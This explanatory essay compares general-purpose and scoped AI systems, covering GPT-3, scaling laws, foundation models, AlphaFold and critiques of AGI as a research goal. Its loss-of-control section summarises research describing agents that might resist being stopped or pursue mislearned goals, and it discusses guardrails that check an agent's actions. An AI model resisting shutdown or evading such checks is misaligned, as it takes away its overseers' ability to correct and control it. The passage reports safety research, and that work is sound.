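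On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 17 points below the best fine-tuned model. It narrowly beat a BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 labelled examples, which scored 69.0, while GPT-3 was given only 32 examples per task. It was weak at comparing two sentences, and on WiC it did no better than chance with any phrasing the researchers tried. In 2020, anyone who needed the highest accuracy on one task would usually still have fine-tuned a model, but GPT-3 made it far easier to try a task that nobody had collected data for.

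A filtering bug left some test material in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues judged that this hardly affected most scores, including LAMBADA's. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the model's arithmetic results. GPT-3 got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, but a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems.

### Scaling laws

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had given OpenAI a reason to expect that a larger model would be better. They trained many language models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest, and measured each one's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. With enough data and training, the loss followed a simple power law:

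$$L(N) = (N_c / N)^{0.076}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary, and $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. By this formula, going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion should cut the loss by about 30 per cent. Similar laws held for the amounts of data and computing, while the shape of the network had little effect on the loss.

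A laboratory could now fit the curve to small models and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, which made building a huge model seem less risky. Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that AGI would need faster computers, and OpenAI now had data to support part of that argument. Brown and colleagues later found that the trend continued as computing increased another hundredfold, with only slight deviations.

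The returns are small, though. The exponent for computing is only 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend had to flatten eventually. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments and says they may change with the conditions.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but customers pay for skills, and some skills appeared abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only about half of its two-digit additions right, while the full model got all of them. Investors could not have predicted that jump from the scaling law.

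### Foundation models

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than 100 people at Stanford, proposed the term "foundation model" for models like BERT and GPT-3, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but thought it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished and that other people build on it.

The 2021 paper "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" sums up the importance of these models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training, without anyone building it in. Homogenization means that more applications rely on the same methods. The paper describes both as growing over the previous 30 years. With early machine learning, many applications came to share a learning algorithm, with deep learning a network design, and with foundation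 models the model itself. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adapted from a few models, such as BERT, which Google's search engine used.

An improvement to the shared model can therefore help every product built on it, and a flaw can spread in the same way. Emergence makes this riskier, since nobody has a full list of what the model can do or how it fails. Bommasani and colleagues' main example of emergence was GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt, which they said nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. The claim that nobody anticipated it seems too strong, because Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to see whether this ability would grow.

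### General models against specialists

By the 2020s, many specialised systems were themselves adaptations of general models, which makes the two kinds harder to compare. For example, in 2024 Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind) used specialised systems to attempt problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2025 it used a version of Gemini, Google's general model.

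AlphaProof, one of the 2024 systems, combined a pretrained language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero, the board-game program. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. The results come from Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

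| | 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2025: Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point short of gold | Gold |
| Input | Problems that people had translated into formal language | The official wording |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |

The problems differ from year to year, so Gemini's seven extra points are weaker evidence than the fact that it needed no translators and kept to the contest's time limit. Gemini was a general model, but Luong and Lockhart report that this version received extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. The specialised systems still had one advantage because a computer could check their proofs, while people had to grade Gemini's.

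In medicine too, a model's results depended on how it was prepared. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4 per cent with a plain prompt containing five fixed examples, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5. Across the study's nine sets of medical questions, GPT-4 with this prompt lost on seven, tied on one and won one by a tenth of a point.

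The researchers then designed a better prompt, Medprompt. For each exam question, it finds the five most similar questions in a training set and shows them to GPT-4 with their answers and step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 per cent, and it beat or equalled Med-PaLM 2 on all nine sets. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored about three points higher when the prompt used its own reasoning than when it used reasoning written by clinical experts.

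Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, but they checked their result by setting aside a fifth of the questions while designing the prompt. GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. Medprompt contains no medical knowledge of its own, though it draws on a stock of medical questions with answers. Nori and colleagues warned that multiple-choice exams don't capture the work of a doctor.

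Specialised models have remained more competitive in medical imaging. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and specialised models that take both images and text. The specialised models often did better on the kinds of image they were built for, but general models frequently matched or passed them after a modest amount of further training on the task. The specialised models' lead may therefore matter most to hospitals without the data or staff to do that training. Specialised systems also lead in predicting the shapes of proteins, the best known being DeepMind's AlphaFold.

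General models have mostly replaced the practice of training a new network from scratch for each task. They have done less to replace specialisation, which now often means giving a general model extra training, a set of worked examples or a good prompt.

### General models in late 2026

By late 2026 people were widely using general models as agents. An agent's model chooses a step, such as running a program or searching the web, then uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it finishes the job. Some of the agent's tools can be specialised programs, much as Nilsson predicted in 1995.

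The clearest evidence of these models' progress is in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements came from square grids, and the number of such pairs in them grew only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for some constant $\delta > 0$, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The proof used tools that algebraic number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for plane geometry.

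The model was general-purpose. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it a special program for searching through proofs, or aimed it at this problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős's problems that the company was using as a test. This is stronger evidence for general models than the Olympiad result, where Gemini had extra mathematical training. However, it applies only to this model and doesn't show what kind of system OpenAI used that September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

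Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's founders include Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two names on the scaling-law paper, and Brown and Mann, the first two on the GPT-3 paper. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Two years earlier, people had translated Olympiad problems into Lean by hand so that a specialised system could work on them.

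A general-purpose model isn't necessarily AGI. "General-purpose" means that a model has many uses, and "foundation model" refers to how a model was made and to its adaptability. Neither term implies a minimum level of ability. BERT, for example, is a foundation model, but it can't classify film reviews until someone fine-tunes it.

Definitions of AGI do set such a level, but they differ on where. The Charter's test is about autonomy and paid work. A model could settle famous conjectures and still fall short of it, because most paid work isn't mathematics and because, as OpenAI wrote in May, people still choose which problems matter and what to pursue next. Wang, who wanted to judge a system by how much and how fast it learns, might object that GPT-3 doesn't retain what it learns from a prompt. It can learn to sort film reviews from eight examples, which is fast, but its weights stay the same,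 so it has to start again if the next prompt doesn't include those examples.

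## Why do critics call for scoped systems, and what do defenders of general ones reply?

Some researchers think AGI is the wrong thing to aim for, partly because nobody agrees on what it is. Many of them want scoped systems instead. The developers of a scoped system specify its intended tasks, users and operating conditions in advance, so that people can test the system against that specification. A program that looks for tumours in adults' chest X-rays is scoped, but a chatbot that will try to answer anything is not. Some critics object to AGI as a research goal, some object to products that nobody can properly test, and some fear that people will lose control of the machines.

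### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals.

One problem is the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to agree because they use the same word. People have used "AGI" for anything from a machine with feelings to a profit target. The 16 co-authors accept that ideas can be contested. They point out that researchers now openly treat privacy and fairness this way, and that fairness has mutually incompatible mathematical definitions. They want the same openness about AGI because they think disagreements about it reflect conflicting values.

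In a goal lottery, luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks enough merit of its own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which measures AGI by economically valuable work. Another of their examples is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation even when they are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly describes AGI as a term that became central to companies' marketing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning, for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while industry invested in expert systems.

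Generality debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. The term is modeled on "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that create more work later. The paper lists eight meanings of generality, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and whether it can do tasks it was not trained on. A laboratory that promises a "general" model without choosing among these meanings has not decided how to judge whether it has succeeded.

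Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe three other traps. In "supercharging bad science", vague concepts produce claims that are hard to refute. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice of values as purely technical, and they give Legg and Hutter's measure as an example. "Normalized exclusion" shuts out affected communities, other disciplines and researchers who cannot afford enough computing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a greater number of goals and approaches, and a wider range of people choosing them. They suggest that the field could spread its computing more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI.

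They also respond to the objection that AGI could remain the goal if it were better defined. Their main example is a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues for graded levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They grant that such work may avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to attract hype however carefully they are defined.

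If the field must have a single goal, these critics would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is the weakest part of their case, because that goal is at least as contested as AGI and even less specific, though they hope democratic deliberation could give it content. Their history of neglected ideas can also be used to defend AGI research, which was itself neglected and had a bad reputation in 2006. A field with many goals might have funded it sooner. Their argument is therefore stronger against AGI's dominance than against pursuing it at all.

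In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to doubt that every approach deserves a share of the computing. He found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and eventually a method that relies on large amounts of computing overtakes the program. In chess, massive search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

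Sutton's claim is about general methods rather than general systems, and several of the successful systems he cites, such as Deep Blue, were narrow. Someone could accept his whole essay and still build only scoped systems, training a large network for each task. The case for general systems also requires skills to transfer, so that learning one thing helps with another. GPT-3 and its successors are good evidence that they do.

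### Testing a system with no stated purpose

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the engineering objection in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument that nobody can design appropriate tests for a system that supposedly does everything, because nobody has established what people should and should not use it for. An engineer can test a lift by loading it beyond its rated weight, but a model sold for any task has no equivalent rating. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". They add that the training datasets are so large that developers are less likely to document or understand them.

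The same paper traces the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement through a group of ideologies, starting with transhumanism, that it calls TESCREAL. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. The testing argument does not depend on the label, because a system without a stated purpose is hard to test whatever its builders believe.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that benchmarks of "general" ability are as arbitrary as the museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. In the book, Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. About 45 per cent of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States,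 and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. For GLUE, a set of English language tasks, researchers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and rejected some for reasons such as licensing.

Companies then made large claims based on these scores. In January 2021 Microsoft said that a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, was "an important milestone toward general AI". Averaging scores across tasks can also mislead, because tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99 per cent. Raji and colleagues recommended using benchmarks only for well-scoped tasks, and studying broader abilities through methods such as audits, error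 analysis and tests designed to make a system fail.

This criticism does not apply to some of the recent evidence for general models. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances is correct regardless of how the problem was chosen. But it is evidence of mathematical ability, and a hospital would learn little from it about whether the same model gives safe advice on drug doses.

One reply is to scope the use instead of the model. A hospital can test a general model on its own X-rays just as it would test a specialised one. But this doesn't help a company that offers the same model to the public for almost any purpose.

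A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee reliable tests, either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. But the same essay supports Gebru and Torres on another point. Organisations that predict criminal or insurance risk mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely because a complex model is hard to test for every condition in which it might be used.

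A narrow system may sometimes be less safe because it is narrow. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that driving is nominally one task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to do it reliably enough. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road knows that a child may follow. Aguirre opposes building AGI, so he had no obvious motive to make this point in favour of general knowledge.

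### AlphaFold as a test case

DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the best example in favor of scoped systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, while finding it by experiment can take months or years.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists had found by experiment. By then scientists had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. The team also used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on those and the experimental data together.

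In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the contest, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists have some warning about which parts not to trust.

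By February 2026, AlphaFold's public database held 240 million predictions and had served more than 3 million researchers in 190 countries, according to TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026). More than a third of the users were in low- and middle-income countries. Fortune (2025) described AlphaFold and its successors as almost as fundamental to biochemistry as microscopes and pipettes. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

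AlphaFold only partly fits Sutton's lesson. It learned from data, but its designers also built in knowledge of physics, geometry and evolution. Sutton expected this kind of built-in knowledge to stop helping in the long run.

AlphaFold also complicates the claim that pursuing AGI crowds out useful scoped work, because DeepMind built it while pursuing AGI. Hassabis told Scientific American, in *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, that the company had always wanted general-purpose algorithms, that games were a convenient place to develop them, and that "the end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold". The project took five or six years before CASP14, and few organisations without a large ambition and a rich owner would have paid for that.

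But DeepMind's interest in proteins had limits. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* quotes John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, who was not surprised by the breakup. He said DeepMind had chosen the problem because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, and that it then did. Protein folding came with a precise question, a large public archive and a regular blind test. Most problems lack some of these, and a company that wants help negotiating contracts may have none.

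Hassabis sees general and scoped systems as complementary. According to daily.dev's *AlphaGo at 10*, he expects AGI to come from combining general models like Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning methods and with specialised tools.

### Loss of control

Aguirre objects to generality only when it is combined with high autonomy and high intelligence. He thinks people can manage systems that are strong in just one of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, was highly capable but narrow, a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but knows little, and a small language model is general but not very capable. He thinks combining any two of the properties takes much more care. He defines full AGI as a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts, and argues that nobody could control one.

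Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to such systems. They would cap the computing power used to train or run a model, which would effectively prohibit superintelligence. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, and the most capable systems would need a licence. Developers could avoid the toughest rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. But he would not exempt every narrow system. He thinks an expert virology program should probably face extra scrutiny even if it only answers questions.

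Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI" and argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. He writes that physicists don't need an AI that is itself a physicist. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but thinks the benefits can wait, whereas a catastrophe might be irreversible. That is little help to people who are ill now. People would also probably give up more by waiting now than when he wrote, because general models have begun to settle mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Some of those models might still count as tools if people kept them under close control.

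Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes mainly from agency, meaning the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the AI satisfies the goal's wording but not its purpose. Or an AI may learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour afterwards. In both cases, staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might resist people who tried to stop it. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody knows how likely this is, but argue that the risk is severe enough to call for precaution anyway.

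Their alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would propose theories to account for the data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would be trained to explain what people say and do, not to imitate or please them.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some files, and its owners accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. If the Scientist AI estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000, it would block the deletion. Because predictions can influence events, as when a forecast affects an election, the Scientist AI could make its predictions as though it did not exist. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single correct solution and more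 computing power would bring the system closer to it. This is a research plan, and the prediction about safety needs testing on a real system.

A Scientist AI could answer questions on any subject, so Gebru and Torres could object that nobody had defined its scope. A general chatbot that only answers questions might worry them too, but Aguirre would accept one if it were not too capable.

These critics also disagree about which dangers are real. Bengio and Aguirre take the risk of human extinction seriously. Gebru and Torres think that talk of existential risk helps companies present themselves as guardians of humanity and avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing to workers, users and the environment. But the two sides share at least one concern. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governance should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test, and Gebru and Torres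 make a similar complaint.

The commercial reply to Aguirre and Bengio is that customers want agents, because a system that only answers questions leaves them to do the rest of the work. Aguirre himself says that companies could capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output by replacing human labour. These incentives explain why companies build agents, but they aren't evidence that agents are safe.

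Keeping a system from becoming an agent is also technically difficult, because someone could turn a question-answering system into one by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. Bengio and colleagues propose ways to stop agency from emerging inside a Scientist AI, but a determined user might add it from outside. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one.

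### Restricting a general model

A middle course is to keep the general model but limit it. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to do this: confining its knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, letting it plan only a short way ahead, or having another AI check what it proposes to do. Aguirre suggests that developers with a fixed amount of computing power could use half for general pretraining and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. This could produce a superhuman specialist that still had the general knowledge needed for a task such as driving.

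Limits on what a system can do are easier to check than limits on what it knows. An engineer can list the files that a coding agent can open, but nobody can list everything a large model has learned. Limits also make a system less useful. An agent that can plan only an hour ahead is safer in some ways, but it can't manage a month-long project.

These restrictions work best while the developer keeps control of the model. Aguirre warns that once a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safety measures, so he wants strong restrictions on what companies may release. That would leave the most capable models with a few large companies, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such companies already have far too much influence over the goals of AI research.
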